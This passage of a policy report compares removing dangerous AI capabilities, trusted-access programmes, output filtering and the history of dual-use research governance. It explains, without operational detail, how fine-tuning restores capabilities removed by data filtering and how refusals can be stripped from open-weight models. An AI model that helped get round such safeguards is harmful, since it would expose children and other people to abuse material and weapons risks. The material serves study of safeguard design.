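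These checks establish who someone is and where they work, but not what they intend. The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were trained scientists, and some might have passed an institutional check. The checks are better at excluding novices, who need a model's help most. Verification also makes dishonest experts easier to trace, which may deter some misuse, but it links real names to sensitive questions. Wybitul recognises the risk of surveillance and leaks, and recommends clear privacy policies and logging methods that protect users' identities.

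### Trusted access in practice

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all run trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to secure their software. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that Glasswing now gives vetted users capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Google's Fairwind programme offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cybersecurity restrictions.

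OpenAI has published the most detail about its rules. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, and later added higher tiers for people willing to prove they work in security. SecurityBrief reports that OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams.

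OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses differ by access tier. Asked to write a working attack for a published software flaw, the ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered safer help, such as a tool to check for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as authorised break-in tests, agreed to run it. OpenAI trained this version mainly to refuse less, not to be more capable.

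In August, OpenAI introduced two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, according to *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (Tarre, 2026). The table summarises OpenAI's rules for them, which now cover models up to GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Access level | General models with fewer refusals | Specialised cyber models | Who can apply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | None | None | No application needed |
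| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | None | Individuals and organisations |
| Daybreak Red | The same models, plus Astra and several newer ones | GPT-5.6 Cyber | Businesses and other organisations |
| Daybreak Red with separate approval | As for Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red organisations |

Unlike GPT-5.5-Cyber, GPT-6 Cyber (released in November) is also more capable. Shao reports that it outperforms the general-purpose Astra on most cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI has therefore partly adopted the two-model approach, in which the public never gets the strongest version. But Astra is still very capable, so most of the difference in what OpenAI's users can do still depends on the policy layer.

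Individual applicants for Daybreak Blue must be adults with a paid plan. They have to verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over the account. OpenAI may still turn them down after considering the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely.

Organisations applying to OpenAI for access must describe their planned work, and the person applying must show a government identity document. Under the terms attached to the application form, customers may not share access and must cover third-party claims if someone misuses their credentials. OpenAI can end access whenever it considers this necessary. It admits that these measures will not prevent all misuse.

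OpenAI designed its biology programmes for organisations. On its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* page, it acknowledges that the standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can apply to use its general models for biology and can separately request GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model.

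GPT-Rosalind's first customers in April 2026 included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), OpenAI reserved access for organisations that do legitimate research, aim to improve human health, and maintain strong security and governance. In May, OpenAI extended access to selected US government and allied partners and to developers of defensive tools, including Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which builds software that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences (OpenAI, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). The model became available to eligible organisations worldwide in September (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026).

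### Who is left out

Independent security researchers can get Daybreak Blue but cannot apply for Red, so they get neither reduced refusals on Astra nor access to the specialised models. This is a real loss, because many people who find software flaws work alone. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue users. OpenAI also bars approved customers from building Daybreak into products for their own clients, and directs them to a separate partner programme.

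In biology, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* makes GPT-Rosalind available mainly to eligible organisations with business agreements, so buying a subscription is not enough to get access. OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*, from October 2026, added sponsored access for eligible university laboratories. A scientist without an institution has no obvious way to get access. Wybitul warns that checks based on certificates could exclude legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue them, and suggests approving those researchers manually.

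Some organisations qualify for access but lack the money or staff to use it. A small hospital may need help with security more than a bank does, but have nobody to review what the model finds. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion for subsidised access, training and technical support for those who protect essential services.

No outside body sets the standard for who should qualify. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that cloud and computing providers verify customers inconsistently and that regulators have no binding system for verifying who gets access to models. One company may therefore accept a researcher or an attacker whom another has rejected.

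### The case for helping defenders first

Defensive value is clearest in cybersecurity. Defenders and attackers look for the same flaws, but a defender who finds one first can have it repaired before anyone exploits it. Denying the capability to everyone would stop defenders from using it to find and fix flaws in the few months before open models catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period a "defender's window" and argues for getting advanced AI to defenders while it lasts.

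This strategy is known as differential access. A developer can promote low-risk tools to all defenders, offer riskier ones to vetted groups, and limit the most dangerous to a few organisations that can keep them secure. It makes sense to give priority to people whose work protects many others. If the maintainers of a widely used program use the model to fix a flaw, a hospital that runs the program is safer once it installs the update, even if it has never used the model.

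Many undiscovered flaws remained in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs many servers, even though developers and security researchers had been inspecting both for years. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also built working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of which were new. In July, a similar study with GPT-5.6 Sol had produced less than a fifth as many Linux attacks.

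The same figures can support an objection, because they cover flaws and attacks but not repairs. Someone has to check each report, write a fix and get it to users. If a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them, the list of unrepaired flaws grows, and an attacker might steal it. OpenAI says *GPT‑6 Cyber* can also develop fixes, which should help with part of this work. But owners still have to install them, and many are slow to do so.

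Each approved organisation also gives attackers another target. Someone who takes over a Daybreak Red account gets a model that can build attacks on Linux servers, and a dishonest employee at an approved organisation may already have access to it. Security keys and monitoring reduce the risk, but it still grows with the number of approved users. A programme small enough to be very secure will leave out many of the defenders it is meant to help.

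OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the argument. According to Shao, it sees security products as important for increasing its sales to businesses. It also decides which paying customers count as defenders. The argument may still be right, but this interest is a good reason to want an outside check on who gets approved. In biology, a few months is too little time to produce a vaccine, so defenders would have to use their head start for something quicker, such as better screening of DNA orders.

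## Content with no lawful use and personal data

Trusted access makes sense only if some people have a good reason to use a capability. Hardly anyone has a good reason to make sexual images of children. Police may need to produce or alter such images in an investigation, and testers may need to check whether a model can generate them, but there is no equivalent of the vaccine group.

The harm also differs from the harms in the frontier safety frameworks. A single image does far less harm than the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it can do lasting damage to a child. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) lists damage to victims' reputation and mental health, and renewed suffering for survivors of earlier abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds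 and reports child sexual abuse material, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

### Abuse images in a training dataset

LAION-5B is a public list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with their captions. The German nonprofit LAION released it in 2022, and developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image models. LAION had tried to keep abuse material out by matching images against digital fingerprints of known material and searching for keywords.

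These checks missed some of it. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected items in the dataset, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a cleaned version without 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection groups and Thiel's team. Cleaning the dataset could not change models that people had already downloaded. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards.

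The suspected items made up fewer than one in a million entries. Thiel thought they probably had some influence on the models, but he also pointed out that a model can combine what it has learned about children with what it has learned about sexual activity. A model trained on a dataset with no illegal images might therefore still be able to generate them.

For this reason, the child-safety nonprofit Thorn and the organisation All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies have pledged to follow their recommendations. According to Creţu and colleagues, nobody had tested whether removing these pictures would work.

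### Testing a filter for children

To prevent a model from combining sexual content with children, a developer has to remove at least one of the two from the training data. Sexual content is hard to define, and versions of Stable Diffusion trained without the images rated most explicit could still produce explicit pictures. An earlier team removed all people from the training data and could not get the resulting model to draw a person, but few users would want such a model. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children, a category with a clearer definition than sexual content.

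They describe security in terms of an attacker's time. The attacker may spend time $t_1$ altering the model and then spends $t_2$ on generating and checking each image. The model is secure against that attacker if

$$t_1 + t_2\,Q_\alpha \ge t_{\max}$$

Here $t_{\max}$ is a period the developer chooses, such as 20 years, and $Q_\alpha$ is the number of attempts the attacker needs to succeed at least once with probability α. If each attempt succeeds with probability r, $Q_\alpha$ is the smallest n for which $1-(1-r)^n \ge \alpha$. If each image takes ten seconds and α is 95%, a 20-year standard would allow at most about one success in 21 million attempts.

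The researchers compared more than 20 automated ways of detecting children in captioned images. The best method found 94% of the images with children, which would leave millions of them in a dataset of billions. The researchers then trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they used a harmless stand-in for abuse material, a child wearing glasses, and asked human raters whether each picture showed one.

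An attacker needed at most 12 prompts to get such a picture from a filtered model with high probability. If that means 95%, at least 22% of attempts succeeded. The filter increased the number of prompts needed, and the children in the pictures looked at least six years older than those from unfiltered models. After fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures of children, the number of prompts fell to roughly that for an unfiltered model, and the age difference fell to two years. Fine-tuning could also restore the concept after a perfect filter.

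Creţu and colleagues conclude that current filters give limited protection to models with private weights and none to open-weight models. Their stand-in for the prohibited content, children wearing glasses, is a common sight, so it may exaggerate how easily a model combines less familiar concepts. The finding on open-weight models is better supported, because capabilities removed by filtering other kinds of data also take little effort to restore.

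The filter also made the models worse at drawing harmless pictures such as playgrounds, and less likely to show young women when asked for a "woman" or a "mother". It removes pictures of children, which have many lawful uses, while abuse material has almost none.

A hosted service can instead block the combination of concepts while still allowing each one separately. Its developer can set the filters to block anything doubtful, because wrongly blocking a picture rarely does the user much harm. The filters must be able to recognise new images, since a list of fingerprints covers only material that someone has already found.

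### What the EU ban on nudification requires

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude or sexual image. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that the EU agreed to ban them after worldwide outrage over nude images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made of people without their consent.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, both in force since December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that produce realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Under either prohibition, a provider may not put a system on the market if:

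1. the system's intended purpose is to produce the material; or
2. anyone could foresee that the system would produce it, the result is reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent this reliably and to correct misuse.

A person or company using a system breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making such material.

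The amended AI Act bans apps built to undress people without their consent, but general image models must instead have effective safeguards. The lawmaker Michael McNamara called this an "outright ban" in the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (June 2026), which is a fair description of the rule for those apps but not for general models. INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from an international network of reporting hotlines, likewise explains that the rule on child abuse material is not a blanket ban on image generators. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act prohibits practices and uses rather than technology, and this was already true before the amendment.

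The regulation's preamble says that the ban should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. Its examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A developer can therefore comply without changing what the model has learned. Removing the capability is another way to comply, because the second rule does not apply to a system that cannot produce the material without significant modification. Filtering images of children out of the training data with today's detectors would probably not be enough.

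It is harder to tell how the ban applies to open-weight models. The preamble mentions open-source release as a factor in deciding which corrections are reasonable after misuse, but it does not say whether removing a model's refusals counts as a "significant technical modification". A developer could argue that it does, since someone has to alter the weights, but a regulator could reply that one small edit is enough to remove the refusals. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until January 8, 2027. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

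### Consent that a filter cannot see

Unlike child abuse material, a nude image of an adult can be lawful if the person consented to it. The ban also allows medical uses and clothing try-on apps that do not expose intimate parts. Removing the capability from the weights would prevent some of these uses. A filter cannot detect consent from a photograph, just as it cannot detect from a grant proposal whether the author is an attacker. Under the regulation, a provider whose system is meant to make intimate images therefore needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.

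The largest nudification sites appear to rely on checkboxes and pop-up warnings. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. The reporters uploaded a realistic AI-generated picture of a person to ten sites. None rejected it for its content, eight began undressing the person without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

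The picture showed no real person, so these results were not violations, but they suggest that the sites check very little. The paper argues that regulators need either full visibility into how sites process images or a lawful way to test them with donated photographs. Access on the first day is also weak evidence of how well the ban will work once authorities start to enforce it.

At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The ban applies directly to the operators of those sites, whatever model they use. But if a regulator closes a site, someone can set up another with the same weights. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, want the rules to also cover the misuse of open-weight models and to require app stores, payment providers and web hosts to check whom they serve. The European Commission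 has already asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services.

Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. Of these 50, eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, and 22 appeared on pages that linked their biography or portrait to a nudification tool. Many of the other results were traces in search engines, some of which may never have led to an image.

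### Severity when the victims are individuals

None of these harms would reach a threshold in the frontier safety frameworks. Lawmakers still banned the systems, because severity can also mean how badly one person suffers. A developer that used only the frameworks' definition of severity would give these harms too little weight.

The number of people harmed by each failure still affects the choice of safeguard. Suppose users try to make a million abusive sexual images a year with a hosted model, and its filters stop 95% of the attempts. The 50,000 images that get through are a terrible result, but the filters have prevented 950,000 separate harms. If the danger is an epidemic, stopping 95% of attempts is much less reassuring, because a single success may do most of the damage. The argument for removal assumed that one failure could be catastrophic. One sexual image can be catastrophic for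 its victim but not for society as a whole, so an imperfect restriction is worth much more against these images than against an epidemic.

The near absence of legitimate users is a better argument for removing a capability than the severity of the harm it could cause. A developer that could delete only a model's ability to make child abuse material would have almost no reason to keep it. Nobody has yet shown how to remove only that ability from a useful image model, so developers have to combine cleaner training data with strict filters.

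### What erasure means for a model

The law can also call for removal when the harm is slight. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example if an organisation processed it unlawfully. They do not have to show that they suffered any harm.

A company can delete a person's entry from a database, but a language model has no such entry. During training, a document about someone slightly changes a very large number of weights, and other documents change the same weights. Often nobody can recover the information. But the model sometimes memorises a passage, particularly one that appears many times in the training data, and can reproduce it word for word.

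The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, concluded in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract personal data from it directly or obtain it by asking the model questions. Regulators have to consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. Output blocking makes it harder to obtain the data through questions, but it does not stop someone who has the weights from extracting it.

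The Board did not choose between removal and blocking. It mentioned both unlearning in response to complaints and measures that stop a model from repeating personal data as ways to reduce the effect on people. It also said that regulators could order a company to erase unlawfully processed data, or to erase the whole model if erasing the data is not possible and the order is proportionate.

Regulators have taken different positions. In April 2023, Italy's data protection regulator allowed ChatGPT to return after OpenAI made several changes, including a way for people to request the erasure of inaccurate information about them. OpenAI said at the time that it was technically unable to correct such errors. Hamburg's regulator argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data, and that people's rights therefore apply to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the weights. By contrast,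 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete facial recognition models developed with its users' pictures in 2021. Such an order is easier to justify for a single-purpose model than for one that many millions of people use for other things.

Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain memorised material, though in copyright cases rather than erasure cases. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in favour of the music rights society GEMA that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies. Earlier that month, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that Stable Diffusion's weights were not an infringing copy because they did not store Getty's pictures. The Munich court's reasoning implies that a filter that blocks the lyrics would leave a copy in the model, while the London court's reasoning implies that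 there may be nothing in the weights to remove.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains why removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's outputs cannot replace each other. In one of the paper's examples, a developer might remove the effect of particular copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man, but the model could still draw the character from what it learned elsewhere. A filter could catch every such drawing, but the effect of the copyrighted pictures would remain in the weights.

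The same distinction applies to personal data. If someone wants a chatbot to stop giving strangers their address, the developer needs to block that output, and deleting one document may not help if the address also appears in others. The developer needs to remove the data if the person objects to the company holding it at all. In practice, this may mean retraining the model, since unlearning mostly suppresses information rather than erasing it.

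Blocking a person's name also affects everyone else who shares it, including people who never asked for the block. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off its answers when it reached certain names, including that of an Australian mayor it had once falsely described as a convicted criminal. To enforce such a block, the company has to keep the name on file.

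## What dual-use research policy decided about dangerous knowledge

Governments and journals faced a similar choice in biology long before AI models could answer questions about viruses. When an experiment shows how to make a pathogen more dangerous, they can suppress the finding, share it only with vetted people, or publish it. These options roughly correspond to removing a capability from a model, offering it through trusted access, and releasing the weights. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk from spreading true information, such as these findings.

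### Classification as the means of control

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were using American research for military purposes. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for little of it. The Reagan administration set its policy in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

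*National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, a 1985 White House directive, applies to federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under the directive, these results should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency has to classify the work, and it should consider whether to do so before it awards the grant.

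Classification is a form of selective access, because people with a security clearance can still read the results. But it shuts out most university scientists and nearly all foreign ones, so it suits weapons laboratories much better than public health. The directive also allowed any restrictions already in US statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article from the period, warned that universities had celebrated too early, because the policy contained a loophole.

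### Experiments of concern

After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the worry shifted from Soviet spies to terrorists who might learn from published biology. In 2004, the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* proposed that experts review seven classes of "experiments of concern" before the work began. These were experiments that would:

1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
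2. make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen more transmissible;
5. change which species it infects;
6. help it evade diagnosis or detection;
7. enable someone to turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

Under the proposal, a local biosafety committee would review each experiment first and pass difficult cases to a national one. The National Academies committee wanted this early step because scientists talk to colleagues and present preliminary results at conferences. They may already have shared much of the information by the time they submit a paper.

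The committee relied on scientists and journals to review publications voluntarily. It endorsed NSDD-189 and declined to support a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" information in biology. It thought a vague category might scare scientists away from research on defences, which it considered a greater risk than the accidental publication of something dangerous. This left few options between secrecy and openness, which became a problem seven years later.

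### The H5N1 papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011, two teams with US government funding produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one in Wisconsin and Tokyo. Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

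The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a body of the kind the 2004 committee had recommended, for advice. The board had no legal authority over publication, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. For the first time, it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work.

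The editors agreed to consider this only if the full results could still reach the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. The government therefore started looking for a secure way to give vetted people access. In January 2012, leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work. The pause lasted more than eight months, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*.

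When the board met again on March 29 and 30, the government still had no such system. The members considered revised manuscripts, new data on the virus and a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's after further revision.

According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority no longer thought the papers would enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also thought the data could help health authorities watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that withholding them could damage cooperation with other countries. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could be used directly to cause harm and doubted that surveillance systems could soon make much use of it.

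One of the six, Michael Osterholm, accused officials in a leaked letter of picking the agenda and speakers to get the board to reverse itself, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*. Both sides agreed that the government urgently needed a way to share sensitive findings selectively.

The majority gave other reasons for the reversal and had new evidence, so the missing system alone does not explain it. But without that system, the government could not meet the journals' condition, so the board's original recommendation could not be put into practice. In November, the NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) described decisions about distributing research as "binary". Scientists could publish openly, or the government could restrict the work severely, for example by classifying it.

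The report lists four features that may justify limiting what scientists communicate:

1. The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm to human or animal populations.
2. The harm could happen soon.
3. Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
4. Misuse would take little further information and only readily available skills and materials.

The NSABB allows that one of the four could be decisive on its own. It is stricter about suppressing a finding entirely, which it reserves for very rare cases that combine severe harm to large populations, inadequate countermeasures, and easy, near-term misuse. Severity alone therefore does not justify suppressing a finding entirely, much as it does not justify removing a capability from a model.

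### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government had no law that let it block the paper directly, so it used European export controls, which cover some dual-use technology but exempt fundamental research. It decided that Fouchier needed an export licence before he could send the manuscript to *Science*.

Fouchier at first said he would never apply for an export licence, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He later applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. He could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without it, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*.

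His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because the centre already had the licence it needed and so had nothing to appeal. The appeals court did not decide whether the work was fundamental research. The Trench quotes Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, as saying that most people assume scientists must still apply for a licence.

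The government could refuse the licence, a power the American board lacked, but licensing did not limit the paper to selected readers either. Once the government approved the export, the journal could show the paper to everyone.

### What selective access would have required

The H5N1 case shows that people who favour selective access have to build it before they need it. While two journals waited, the government had about four months to settle the legal questions and set up a system to identify legitimate users worldwide. OpenAI's Daybreak programme and similar schemes already check users and let the developer revoke their access. A hosted model with trusted access is therefore close to the middle option the board wanted.

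Vetting readers would have been hard. The people with a legitimate need included health officials in countries where the virus was circulating, and some of those countries might have objected to an American list of approved readers. AI developers have the same problem when they base eligibility on certificates or institutions that many countries lack.

Redaction also came late, after Fouchier had spoken in Malta and the journals had the manuscripts. The NSABB wrote that institutions should identify dual-use issues early in a project. The equivalent for an AI developer is deciding what to include in the training data, because what the model learns from it will be hard to remove later.

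### How later US policy sorts research

The US government issued its first general policy on dual-use research in the life sciences on March 29, 2012, the day the board reconvened. Until 2026, US policy sorted research mainly by whether it involved a listed agent, whether the result scientists could reasonably expect made it a worrying type of experiment, and whether that result could seriously threaten public health or security.

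The May 2024 policy combined earlier rules into two categories. Category 1 covered dual-use research of concern involving any of a broad list of agents and toxins. Category 2 covered work expected to make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous, and required more review. Research in either category could go ahead if reviewers approved it and scientists followed a plan for limiting the risks.

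This policy was due to take effect in May 2025. On May 5, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Reason (2025) reported in September that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20.

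Under the new policy, research with any biological agent, not just those on a fixed list, counts as dangerous gain-of-function research if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences". Most of the outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or a wider host range, resemble those on the 2004 list, and one covers recreating an extinct or eradicated agent. The harmful consequences can include an information hazard.

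Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this definition. If a project only has the potential to meet it, an independent body reviews the plans, and the scientists have to change the experiments to avoid the dangerous result. This is stricter than the 2024 approach, which let reviewers approve the dangerous work itself with suitable precautions.

Dropping the list helps because an engineered microbe can be dangerous even if nobody has thought to list it. But it also makes a committee's decision harder to predict. A project has the "potential" for a dangerous result if experts would expect that result with "non-trivial likelihood", and two committees could easily disagree about what that means.

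The prohibition also applies to scientists who want to prevent epidemics. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts warn that the restrictions could weaken preparedness. The U.S. government exempts the development of essential medical products and allows faster review in emergencies. But a vaccine developer may depend on an earlier experiment that was not meant to develop a product, and the exemption would not obviously cover that experiment.

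The policy mostly controls whether scientists do an experiment rather than what they may say about it. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the health department's preparedness office, says the government does not intend to impede publication. But the plan for a reviewed project may include warning a journal before submission or limiting how the team shares information.

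The prohibition generally does not cover work done only on computers, even if a scientist uses a model to design a new form of a biological agent. It applies once someone proposes to make the agent, or if the computer work involves a country or organisation the government considers a concern. The policy also creates an interagency group to monitor AI developments. The policy does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, as Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out.

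So the government stops the laboratory work but not the digital design. This is reasonable if the laboratory work is the main obstacle for an attacker. But the policy binds only institutions that receive federal research funds and encourages others to follow it, so it doesn't prevent someone from taking the design to a laboratory without federal funding.

In late 2026, the new system was still replacing the old one. The policy set deadlines of mid-October for creating the independent review body, mid-November for agencies to issue guidance, and mid-January 2027 for research institutions to set up their own review committees. The suspension from the 2025 order stays in force until the agencies' guidance and the review system are in place.

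### Biosecurity levels for data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, the 2026 proposal that recommends trusted research environments, applies the same kind of sorting to AI training data, defining five Biosecurity Data Levels based on what a model could learn from the data. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
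| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers most biological data | Open, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants | Managed access, with logs and limits on downloads |
| 2 | Traits such as host range and environmental stability in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity and hardware security keys |
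| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use, in a trusted research environment |
| 4 | Enhanced forms of such traits in viruses likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a trusted research environment |

The controls would apply only to newly created data, so the viral sequences already in public databases would stay there. This is a serious gap, because those sequences were enough to undo much of the filtering in Evo 2. The controls are meant mainly for functional data, which record what a virus or its variants do in experiments. Such data are expensive to produce, and an attacker could not easily replace them.

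If the controls worked, they would make removal more durable. A developer could publish a model trained without the restricted data, and an attacker could no longer download the data needed to restore the missing capability. Users of the research environments would also not be allowed to export the raw weights of models trained on the most hazardous material.

The proposal assumes that a model needs data closely related to the capability in question. It acknowledges that some models predict from sequences alone how well viruses will do, and that its levels would need revision if models generalise well from such data. In the protein experiments, training on non-viral measurements restored part of a filtered model's ability with viruses, which gives some reason for concern.

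Past research policy also shaped the proposed institutions. The proposal criticises rules that depend on what scientists can "reasonably anticipate", and calls for an independent Pathogen Data Board to write more objective ones. The rules would apply to all scientists, whoever funds them. Researchers would get decisions within a guaranteed time and could appeal to a neutral body.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is more sceptical of restricting data. It argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points enable a risky prediction but not a related beneficial one, so developers would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would be impractical and would hinder research.

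The protein experiments partly answer this objection, since filtering out viral proteins did little harm to performance outside virology. But the filtering also weakened the viral predictions that vaccine researchers want, so the National Academies are right that a filter cannot easily separate harmful uses from beneficial ones within virology. Tiered access handles this problem better than exclusion because approved researchers can still train on all the data.

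Another objection is that access controls could slow the response to a new outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first days of COVID-19. Under the proposal, policymakers would lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once they had recognised the outbreak, but scientists often need to share data to recognise it.

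Researchers have also proposed tiers for the models themselves. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, would match the checks on a tool's users to the tool's level of risk. Yassif, also of NTI, argues that access to data "cannot be an all-or-nothing approach", but says it is still unclear how broad the controls need to be.

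### A paper and a model compared

Publishing a model's weights is much like publishing a paper. Anyone can copy either one, so the publisher can't take it back. In both cases, early decisions are better than late ones, and defenders are often among the people who most need the dangerous material.

The comparison is weaker for a hosted model, because its developer can give users different levels of access and see how they use it. A journal gives every reader the same text and cannot see what they do with it. Restriction is therefore a better option for AI than it was for the H5N1 papers, as long as the weights stay private.

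Openness also has a different purpose in science, where other researchers need a paper's methods to check its results. Redacting those methods damages the scientific record, but if a company stops its chatbot from explaining them, researchers can still check the paper. Safety researchers have reasons to want open weights, but not the ones that led the 2004 committee to defend open publication.

In other respects, a model is harder to control than a paper. The board could point to the details that the journals should leave out, but a developer cannot find a corresponding passage in a model's weights. A capable model may also infer some of what the developer left out.

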